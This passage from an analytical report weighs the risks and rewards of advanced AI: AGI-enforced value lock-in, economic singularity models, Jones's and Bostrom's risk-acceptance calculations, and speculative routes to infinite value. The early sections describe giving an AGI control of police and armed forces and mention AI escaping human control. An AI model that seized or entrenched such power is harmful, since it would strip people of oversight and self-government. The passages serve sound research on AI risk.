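In Thorstad's calculations, reducing risk is worth much more if the danger ends soon. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the gain falls back to a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make the world safe so soon, but he explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI will.

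MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any task a person can, might make a constitution last. He imagines a dominant power, or a group of allies, training an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it. They give the AGI control over the police and armed forces, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution. They store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original to check working versions that have learned and changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

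The rulers wouldn't need a perfect system at the start. If they could secure ten years in power, they could use them to secure the next twenty, and then forty. Going from ten years to more than a million takes 17 doublings. If each extension has a 99% chance of working, the whole chain has an 84% chance, but if each has a 90% chance, the whole chain has only a 17% chance.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the technical case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Storing information is the easy part, because if a computer keeps many copies of a file and uses the majority version, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping an AI's motives fixed is harder, because it has to keep learning, and learning may change them. An institution could reset its AIs often, have them check one another, or forbid lines of thought that might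 change their values. Even so, Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate, whereas a civilisation that fills the galaxy would have to keep changing.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders, yet their values change greatly, and software rots. He also doubts that one power will take over the world, and expects any that did to meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years. The point about aliens hardly matters here, because a billion years is 10 million centuries, but his other objections are serious. Resetting an AI to its original state would counter rot, and no firm or nation has ever had that option, but nobody has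 tested it over even one century. It also requires designers who can give an AI the values they intend in the first place.

The reply matters even if it is improbable. If AI has a one-in-five chance of cutting later risk as steeply as in the 160-century case, the expected gain is about 32 centuries. Only someone nearly certain that AI will not make the world much safer would arrive at figures as low as Thorstad's.

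If the first powerful AI fixes the values that govern everything afterwards, it matters a great deal who builds it, even if a rival would otherwise have built it.

### Vast losses

The same methods could preserve something terrible. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to upload his mind and staff the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He adds that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A regime that designed its citizens to be loyal would not need to watch them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that AI could also let countries try to deter attacks with weapons of mass destruction by committing irrevocably to retaliate, even at great cost to themselves.

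These outcomes can be far worse than extinction. In the worked example, building now had an expected utility of 800 because failure meant extinction, which was worth 0. If every failure instead produced a lasting tyranny as bad as the good future is good, the figure would fall to 600. If half the failures were five times as bad as this tyranny and the rest meant extinction, it would fall to 300, slightly less than the 307 for never building. Multiplying all these utilities by a trillion would not change how the options rank.

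Tarsney's p, the change in the probability of a good outcome, can be negative for the same reason. If p is negative, a more stable civilisation makes the expected loss larger. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may still be necessary to keep bad values out, and suggest locking in basic rights while leaving other matters open to democratic voting or moral reflection.

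## Could AI bring infinite consumption, and what risk would that justify?

So far this report has measured the value of a good future, V, in lives or years. Economists more often measure it in consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. In some of their models, AI drives consumption to infinity at a finite date, which is called an economic singularity. How much risk this would justify depends on whether the people deciding have a utility function with a ceiling.

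### How growth can reach infinity

Let A be the level of technology, set to 1 today, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = gA^(1+φ)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of gA^φ. If φ is zero, technology grows at the rate g forever, which is ordinary exponential growth. If φ is positive, every advance speeds up the next. The solution is then

A(t) = (1 − gφt)^(−1/φ)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(gφ).

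With g = 2% and φ = 0.5, that happens after 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 years. Technology doubles in the first 29 years, again in the next 21 and again in the next 15. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a century. A reaches 4 after 50 years, 100 after 90 years and 10,000 after 99. With steady growth of 2%, it would reach only 7.4 after a century.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on φ, which is hard to measure. If φ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the singularity is 500 years away, and if φ is zero or negative, it never comes. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind, with φ equal to 1, to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is about eight billion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which recounts the episode,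 notes that an equation like this gives a date without any measure of its uncertainty.

Known physics limits output, so I don't take infinite consumption literally. The assumption is still useful, because if infinite consumption doesn't justify a given risk, no smaller gain in consumption does either.

### What AI would have to automate

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady pace. In the second, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which can happen if machines also take over research.

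As long as people do the research, the number of researchers limits how fast new ideas arrive. Once machines can do every research task, new ideas raise output, some of that output goes into building more machines, and those machines find more ideas. In the model, the stock of ideas, A, grows at dA/dt = KA^φ, where K is the stock of machines. Because K grows along with A, the system behaves like the simpler equation above and reaches infinity whenever φ is positive.

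Automating most of research may not be enough to produce infinite consumption. If every task is essential and machines do only some of them, the human tasks limit how fast research can go. One round of automation makes research more productive but doesn't change its long-run growth rate unless φ equals 1. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is faster, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but it is still steady.

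Aghion and colleagues also describe a case where partial automation is enough. It requires that a large enough supply of machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and research output rises with the square root of the existing stock of ideas. Output then reaches infinity if doubling the stock of ideas would raise output by more than about 41%, with the same machines and workers. (Charles Jones, one of the three, has since noted that the last step of the published proof is wrong, and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

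I doubt that machine work can replace human work so easily in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. More efficient AI would be like having more students.

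Some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. But a feedback loop is not necessarily an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Both papers warn that shortages of computing power or data could break the loop.

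Even infinitely capable software would not by itself make output infinite. Aghion and colleagues treat physical tasks separately and find that, if those tasks are essential, infinite output also requires the software to improve them without limit.

### Why it may not happen soon

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much the remaining human tasks would hold the economy back. They call such tasks weak links. In their model, σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

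(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the US economy, and becomes infinitely productive at it. They use σ = 0.3, so output would be multiplied by 1.5^0.43, or about 1.19, making the economy less than a fifth larger. The result is sensitive to σ. At 0.75 the economy would become 3.4 times as large, and at 1 it would become infinite.

They then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In terms of the equation at the start, the computer case has φ = 1.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2%, which gives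 a singularity after

1/(0.042 × 1.06) ≈ 22 years

The full simulation takes about 40 years because the weak links slow it down. These numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each period.

Another obstacle is that ideas may become harder to find, which would make φ negative. Aghion and colleagues consider two possible reasons. One is that people need ever longer to learn what others have discovered, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge may avoid. The other is that the easy discoveries are used up, in which case AI faces the same problem, since it "would not change what is in the pond" of possible discoveries. The laws of nature can also limit progress on an essential task. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics has kept improvements in power plants modest.

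In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links. Someone can believe that AI will improve very quickly and still expect slow growth, as Charles Jones does, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic data. In his model, a singularity requires that computing can easily replace other inputs. If it can, productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of income should rise. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

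One of those signs, a rising capital share of income, has appeared in American data. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use, the share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. But a rising capital share can have many causes.

We can use the equation for A to judge how informative signs like these are. A singularity t years away requires growth of 1/(φt) today, so if φ is 1, a singularity ten years away requires 10% growth already. That is five times the 2% growth at the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulation of American business. But a singularity a century away would be almost impossible to detect now. In the example with φ = 0.5, growth rises only from 2% to 2.8% in the first 29 years. The equation would also change abruptly if AI took over the last human tasks in research, and we can't rule that out from past data.

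Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can do great harm, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab long before AI could make everyone rich.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

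An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), calculates how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. The utility function is that of the people deciding, and the model does not cover what the AI itself should value.

Running the AI for T years raises each person's consumption from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). The chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ is the extinction risk per year. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. If extinction has a utility of 0, the expected utility per person is proportional to

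e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply every option by the same amount, so they don't affect the choice.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole value of life at the current level of consumption. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. People should stop when the two are equal, at a consumption level c* where

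v(c*) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the US is worth about $250,000 and that annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less, so v rises. They should run the AI until v reaches g/δ.

How quickly v rises depends on the utility function. Jones uses constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a family of functions in which a parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value:

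u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, known as log utility. When γ is greater than 1, the function is bounded above and ū is the ceiling. If we set today's consumption to 1 and choose ū so that v is 6, the three functions are 6 + ln c for γ = 1, 7 − 1/c for γ = 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3. They give these utilities:

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
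|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the highest utility that any amount of consumption could give them.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. Under log utility, v equals 6 + ln c, so people should run the AI until ln c is 4, which takes 40 years and raises consumption 55-fold. The chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Their expected utility rises only from 6 to 6.7, because the risk of extinction offsets most of the gain from being 55 times richer.

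With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today, so people run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. With γ = 3, they stop after 2.4 years and accept about 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, even under log utility. Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration, and the gap between them is far smaller than the disagreement among experts.

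By this formula, poorer people should accept more risk. Someone who consumes half the American average and has γ = 2 values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would want to run even the riskier AI until their consumption reached 86% of the average. The formula breaks down for much poorer people because 7 − 1/c is negative below about $5,700 a year, which would make their lives worse than death. The function is unreliable at such low consumption, and economists have just as little evidence about how it behaves at a thousand times today's consumption.

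### Infinite consumption when utility has a ceiling

Jones does not apply the static model to a singularity, so the calculation in this paragraph and the next is my own. Suppose AI brings a one-off extinction risk x and, if all goes well, an immediate jump to infinite consumption. Without AI, consumption stays where it is. With γ = 2, the jump raises utility from 6 to 7, so it is worth taking if

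(1 − x) × 7 > 6

or x below 1/7, about 14%. With γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5, and the limit is 1/13, about 8%. Under log utility, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

If utility has a ceiling, infinite consumption justifies little more risk than a large finite increase does. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption already justifies a 13% risk. Log utility has no ceiling, so the justified risk keeps rising with consumption, though slowly. A tenfold rise justifies a 28% risk, a millionfold rise 70%, and a rise by a factor of 10^40 about 94%. Designers with log utility would therefore accept far more risk than designers with γ = 2, even if infinite consumption were impossible.

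Jones also has a richer model, in which consumption grows at 2% a year without AI, people discount the future, and the decision to use AI carries a one-off risk. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, first when AI affects only consumption and then when it also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
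|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, a singularity justifies a risk of only 1/14 here, half as much as in the static calculation. Growth of 2% a year would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, so AI's only benefit is getting them there sooner. If people barely discount the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because reaching the ceiling slightly sooner is worth almost nothing compared with the endless future they would be risking.

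Jones sees the willingness to accept any risk short of certain annihilation as a reason to find log utility unappealing. That is a judgment about the conclusion, and it isn't evidence of what anyone's γ is.

### Longer lives don't hit the same ceiling

Halving the death rate raises the justifiable risk much more than going from 10% growth to a singularity does. With γ = 2, it would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI didn't speed up growth at all. Additional consumption improves each year of life by less and less, while a longer life adds whole years. Extinction takes whole years away, so Jones describes longer life and extinction as "in the same units".

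When AI also reduces deaths, caring more about the future makes people willing to accept more risk. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, including deaths, it is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant benefit is then worth 11 times as much with AI because it lasts longer. The acceptable risk rises above 90% for every γ in the table. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't reduce deaths, the acceptable risk is 3.1% for γ = 2 and 0.9% for γ = 3.

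Part of this effect comes from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. Jones therefore gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this.

Total value can therefore be unlimited even if the value of each person's consumption has a ceiling. These models add up utility across people, so the total grows in proportion to the number of lives. A future with 10^38 minds would be worth an enormous risk compared with never building AI, even if each mind's utility could never exceed 7. For an agent's overall utility to be bounded, the value of additional lives would need a ceiling too.

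Jones's model leaves out safety work and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Like Bostrom's 97% figure, the model treats a chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table shows.

### What the 97% figure means

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a payoff that is mainly longer life. He finds that if the extinction risk is below 97%, launching superintelligence at once gives people alive today a higher life expectancy than never launching it.

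The 97% figure isn't an estimate of the actual risk, and it doesn't show that launching now is better than waiting. It also gives a distant year the same weight as a near one. A discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom calls medium, lowers the threshold to 44%. Both thresholds apply only to the risk that everyone dies. The tolerable risk of AI escaping human control could be higher, since such an AI might leave many people alive.

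The timing model lets safety improve while people wait. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if this is negative. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year, which makes r about 0.051. The best delay is then 8.8 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32%. Life expectancy is 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. A 30-year wait would cut the risk to 11%, but more than half of today's people would be dead before the launch, and life expectancy would be about 610 years.

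The launch would still be very dangerous. One reader of the paper tested how much this risk depends on ignoring future generations, by supposing that people cared modestly about them, enough to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for them. In the example above, people would then wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall by half, to about 16%.

Bostrom expects safety to improve unusually fast in the first weeks or months after the system exists, with diminishing returns after that. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their own work. He therefore recommends a brief pause at that stage, and in some cases, under the models, it is better to reach that stage sooner. If tests during the pause show that the system is dangerous, the best policy is to keep waiting.

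These models also include diminishing returns, but to length of life. Bostrom uses CRRA utility with γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics. This utility function has no ceiling because γ is below 1. Applied to the simple choice between 1,400 years and 40, it lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. A utility function with a ceiling could lower it much further. If 40 more years already gave people half the utility that any lifespan could, no extension of life would justify a risk above 50%.

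Bostrom discusses one such view, which compares a life to a cup that is full after about 70 years. On this view, the best delay would be significantly longer, partly because the young would have more to lose from an early launch. He rejects it, arguing that extra years seem to matter less in old age because old people today are often ill, lonely or in pain, and superintelligence could change that. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people want to go on living at 80, but it is little evidence of how they would value their thousandth year.

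The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best date for society as a whole also moves earlier.

### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to consider only people alive today, especially because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom says openly that he leaves future people for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for haste and then, when challenged, say he only calculated what follows from one moral view. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to answer this question first, and dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

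He also argues that the paper misjudges what living people want, because many of them care about humanity's future as well as their own lifespan. If you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept to live to 1,000, he expects they would reject the whole idea rather than name 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does consider concern for other people. He suggests that love for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out love for parents, which favours speed, but this covers only relatives who are already alive.

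Bostrom has answered similar criticism from other readers. He says the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, developing advanced AI raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He compares the focus on existing people to one party in a "moral parliament", whose position is worth working out separately, and does not endorse it as a complete moral view. He adds that governments in practice act more as if they were serving their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. In the paper, he says its models do not support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes.

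One critic asked Bostrom to consider a different deal, in which 97% of people today are killed so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The simple model gives this the same value as a 97% chance of extinction. If you care about future generations at all, the deal is better, since the survivors could rebuild, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the deal leaves people with very unequal lives, which some also count as bad. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the model includes neither, and neither makes the 97% chance of extinction easier to accept.

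I think the replies settle what the 97% figure means, but they don't address Häggström's point about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, but surgeons normally need the patient's permission to operate, however good the odds.

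## Could AI open a route to infinite value?

The infinite consumption in economists' models is a simplification, but physicists and philosophers have proposed ways a civilisation might actually produce infinitely many thoughts or happy lives. Most of these would work only if accepted physics is wrong or incomplete. Even if one worked, it would have infinite value only for people whose utility function has no upper bound.

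### Endless thought on finite energy

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life in an ever-expanding universe could think forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a copy running at a lower temperature would have the same experiences more slowly. A human body at 300 kelvin gives off about 200 watts, so if a moment of consciousness lasts a second, it uses 200 joules. A copy at 3 kelvin would run a hundred times slower on a ten-thousandth of the power. Each moment would take 100 seconds but use only 2 joules.

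Suppose the temperature falls in proportion to t^(−p), where t is time. The amount of experience and the energy used are then proportional to

∫ t^(−p) dt and ∫ t^(−2p) dt

Total experience is infinite if p is at most 1, and total energy use is finite if p is more than 1/2. Any value of p that meets both conditions gives endless experience for a finite amount of energy, a requirement that *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls "Dyson's condition".

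Waste heat complicates this, because the heat a mind produces falls with the square of its temperature but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so a cold enough mind overheats. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate for longer and longer periods, continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps. If its temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in inverse proportion to the square root of time, each tenfold increase in the age of the universe brings the same amount of experience as the previous one, using about 32% as much energy. All the later periods together therefore use less than half as much energy as the first.

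The temperature has to keep falling forever. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), Krauss and Starkman point out that accelerating expansion prevents this, because faint radiation from the horizon sets a minimum temperature.

They argue that the scheme would fail even if the acceleration stopped. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, and over an endless series of ever longer sleeps, some clock will fail with nobody awake to repair it. Finite matter also means finite memory, so the civilisation must eventually erase something, which costs energy, or repeat thoughts it has already had. They conclude that "no finite system can perform an infinite number of computations" with finite energy. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson proposed solving the memory problem by storing information in the angles between objects such as stars, since the capacity of such a memory would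 grow as the universe expanded, but this would not prevent the alarm clocks from failing.

Krauss and Starkman allow that, on optimistic assumptions, a computer that erases nothing could repeat the same finite set of computations forever, though they would not call this life. Someone who counts every happy moment, including exact repeats, might still give this repetition infinite value. But the computer would eventually use up its energy correcting errors.

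An endless supply of energy would avoid some of these problems. Sandberg and Manheim think that without dark energy, a civilisation could keep settling other galaxies and gathering matter indefinitely, until something else, such as proton decay, stopped it. Krauss and Starkman, however, calculate that the universe's expansion thins matter out faster than a collecting machine can extend its reach, so a civilisation could gather only a finite amount.

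### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

A hypercomputer is a machine that can do what no ordinary computer can, such as finish infinitely many steps. If it took one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after that, and so on, it would finish them all within two seconds. But quantum mechanics links the speed of a step to the energy it needs, so halving the time roughly doubles the energy. The hundredth step would need about 6 × 10^29 times as much energy as the first, and at some point the machine would collapse into a black hole.

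The physicist Frank Tipler argues in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed, the energy available to life could grow without limit. The universe's gravitational energy would become more and more negative, which would keep the total at zero. Life could then think faster and faster and fit an infinite amount of experience into the finite time left. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist David Deutsch's summary that the universe is finite in space and time but the number of possible computational steps is unlimited.

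Tipler goes further and argues that the laws of physics require both the collapse and life's survival. The universe's accelerating expansion is strong evidence against a collapse. Even if dark energy faded and a collapse followed, life would have to spread through the whole universe and steer the collapse. Krauss and Starkman expect a civilisation in a collapsing universe to have only finite energy before the end.

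Sandberg and Manheim also mention faster-than-light travel, which would allow people to send signals into the past and so build hypercomputers. They can't rule it out, but they think it would create worse problems for theories of value than a finite limit does, because it would no longer be clear when value exists or which action caused it.

A machine that could finish infinitely many steps would create infinite value only if it used them to run endless happy minds. Using them to settle questions in mathematics might be extremely useful, but the value would still be finite.

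### Making new universes

According to the theory of inflation, our universe expanded exponentially in its first fraction of a second. In the usual account, the cause was a false vacuum, a state of space that holds a great deal of energy and releases it only slowly. Its energy density stays the same as it expands, which under general relativity produces strong gravitational repulsion. This repulsion can expand a tiny patch into a whole universe, because the negative energy of gravity balances the energy of the new matter.

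Alan Guth, who proposed the theory, calculates in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* that a patch of false vacuum weighing about 10 kilograms would be enough to do this. But the patch would be only 10^−24 centimetres across, which makes it more than 10^55 times as dense as an atomic nucleus. No foreseeable technology could produce it.

*From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) describes how the new universe would create its own space rather than push ours aside. A wormhole would connect the two universes, looking from our side like a tiny black hole, and then pinch shut.

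The bubble's starting conditions are an obstacle as well as its density. *The universe out of a breathing bubble* (2008) summarises Farhi and Guth's earlier result that a bubble of false vacuum large enough to become a universe must start from a singularity, where the known laws break down. Nobody knows how to make one, and a bubble that starts without a singularity is too small and collapses. In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990), Farhi, Guth and Guven suggested that a small bubble might turn into a larger one of the same mass by quantum tunnelling, which lets a system cross a barrier it couldn't cross under classical physics. One of their two methods of calculating the probability had flaws, and the other led to a geometry that was not an ordinary spacetime, so they could only conjecture the probability.

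Physicists have since proposed starting the new universe from a magnetic monopole, which might make tunnelling unnecessary. Monopoles are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, and nobody has found one. Ansoldi and colleagues add that planned accelerators might reach the required energies if certain ideas from string theory are right, but experimenters might be unable to tell a new universe from an ordinary microscopic black hole.

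If it worked, the makers could not visit the new universe, help anyone in it or learn whether it contained life. Manheim raises this in a LessWrong discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, the post announcing his paper with Sandberg. He says we would control only how many universes we made, not what was in them. The researcher Carl Shulman accepts this but thinks controlling the number is enough. If each universe gives rise to others without end, making twice as many starts twice as many endless lines of universes.

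Whether creating universes is good depends on what they contain. Reducing Suffering's *Lab Universes Creating Infinite Suffering* warns that creating them could multiply suffering without limit. Someone who thinks an average universe contains more suffering than happiness should want to prevent anyone from creating one, and would count an AI's ability to create one as a possible infinite loss.

### Getting out of a simulation

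If our world is a computer simulation, the limits we observe may apply only inside it. Shulman suggests that simulators would disproportionately live under laws of physics that allow abundant, perhaps unlimited, computation. One objection is that the main argument for thinking we are simulated relies on what a civilisation could compute under our own physics, so it loses much of its support if the simulators' physics is completely different. A reply in the same discussion is that the argument weakens only gradually, since people already build models of worlds with other laws.

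Living in a simulation could offer a route to infinite value only if we could also influence the simulators' universe, as Manheim points out. That influence would have to last forever or reach infinitely many people there. We don't know what the simulators want, and they could presumably switch us off.

### What AI would contribute

AI can't change the laws of physics. If nothing can stay below the horizon's temperature without using energy, a superintelligence can't either. But AI could find out sooner which routes to infinite value are open, if any, and then do the engineering.

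Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that physics allows a usable route to infinite value, and that any flourishing civilisation would eventually find it. In the earlier example, the chance of a flourishing future was 80% if designers built AI now, 88% if they waited 30 years and 30% if nobody ever built it. The chances of reaching infinite value are then 0.08%, 0.088% and 0.03%. Building AI now gives a much better chance than never building it, but waiting is still best. Starting 30 years sooner would not increase the value of an infinite future, because it would be infinite either way.

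### Correlated choices in an infinite universe

One route needs no new physics. In *On infinite ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what follows if the universe already contains infinitely many people very like you. Bostrom, in *Infinite Ethics*, says recent cosmology suggests the world is probably infinite and so contains infinitely many planets and people. Carlsmith quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who regards the question as open. If there are infinitely many people, almost all of them would be too far away for us ever to affect.

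Suppose you are deciding whether to spend $5,000 on a family holiday or on a donation that will save one life. If infinitely many people just like you face the same choice, your donating is strong evidence that they donate too. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news, including about things you can't cause, so your donation counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your action count, which are one life saved and one holiday given up.

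The dispute between these theories usually centers on Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, but people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer. Shulman argues that anyone who would take only the closed box should also multiply the effects of their ordinary choices by the number of their copies, and he thinks we probably face infinite stakes for this reason. Carlsmith considers this the most plausible way of doing infinite good, although he says he has not studied the cosmology.

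Sandberg and Manheim reply that the universe may be finite even beyond the part we can reach. They also find it "a bit perverse" to use such decision theories to overturn the results-based kind of ethics that justified them, since most arguments for these theories are that people who follow them get better results. This objection seems weak, because an argument that starts from money in boxes can still have surprising consequences elsewhere. Manheim's other suggestion, to rescale value so that the total stays finite, is more promising. If every option affects the same number of copies in the same way, saving ten lives is still ten times better than saving one.

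This route doesn't depend on AI. If it exists, even everyday choices such as what to eat already have infinite consequences, just as building AI would. This possibility could still change how AI designers think about risk. Suppose an AI project has an 80% chance of success, and infinitely many similar designers make the same decision. If the projects succeed or fail independently, about 80% of those civilisations flourish, so the decision is more like a policy with a known failure rate than a gamble with everything. But if the projects all rely on a safety method that can't work anywhere, they all fail.

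### Why any chance might seem to be enough

Carlsmith says that we should give at least some credence to all these routes, because someone who assigns a probability of zero can never change their mind, whatever evidence appears. Let p be the probability that an action leads to an infinitely good outcome. If everything else at stake is finite, the action's expected utility is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞

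for any p above zero. Carlsmith imagines a world where everyone is miserable and you can press one of two buttons. The blue one guarantees a utopia that lasts trillions of years. The red one has a one-in-a-Graham's-number chance of a utopia that never ends, where Graham's number is so large that nobody could write out its digits. Expected utility favours red. It still favours red if the prize is a single, barely conscious, slightly happy lizard floating in space forever, and if pressing the button also tortures a zillion kittens.

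Huge finite payoffs cause some of the same problems, but their expected utility still depends on their probability. With an infinite payoff, a 99% chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance give the same expected utility. Never building AI also has infinite expected utility, since people might find a route to an infinite payoff without it. If an infinite loss is also possible, the sum contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

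So the argument doesn't show that anyone should build AI, even if every step is right. To recommend an action, we need an extra rule, such as choosing the action most likely to lead to an infinitely good future. In the example above, following that rule would mean waiting. The rule also treats all infinitely good futures as equally good, and comparing them is a separate problem.

### If physics is wrong

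Sandberg and Manheim concede that accepted physics could be wrong, and that any chance of this makes the expected value infinite. But they think the chance is very small, because new theories usually add to old ones and have tended to tighten limits. Relativity allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure and control at small scales. Even if most of the known limits turned out to be wrong, others might well replace them.

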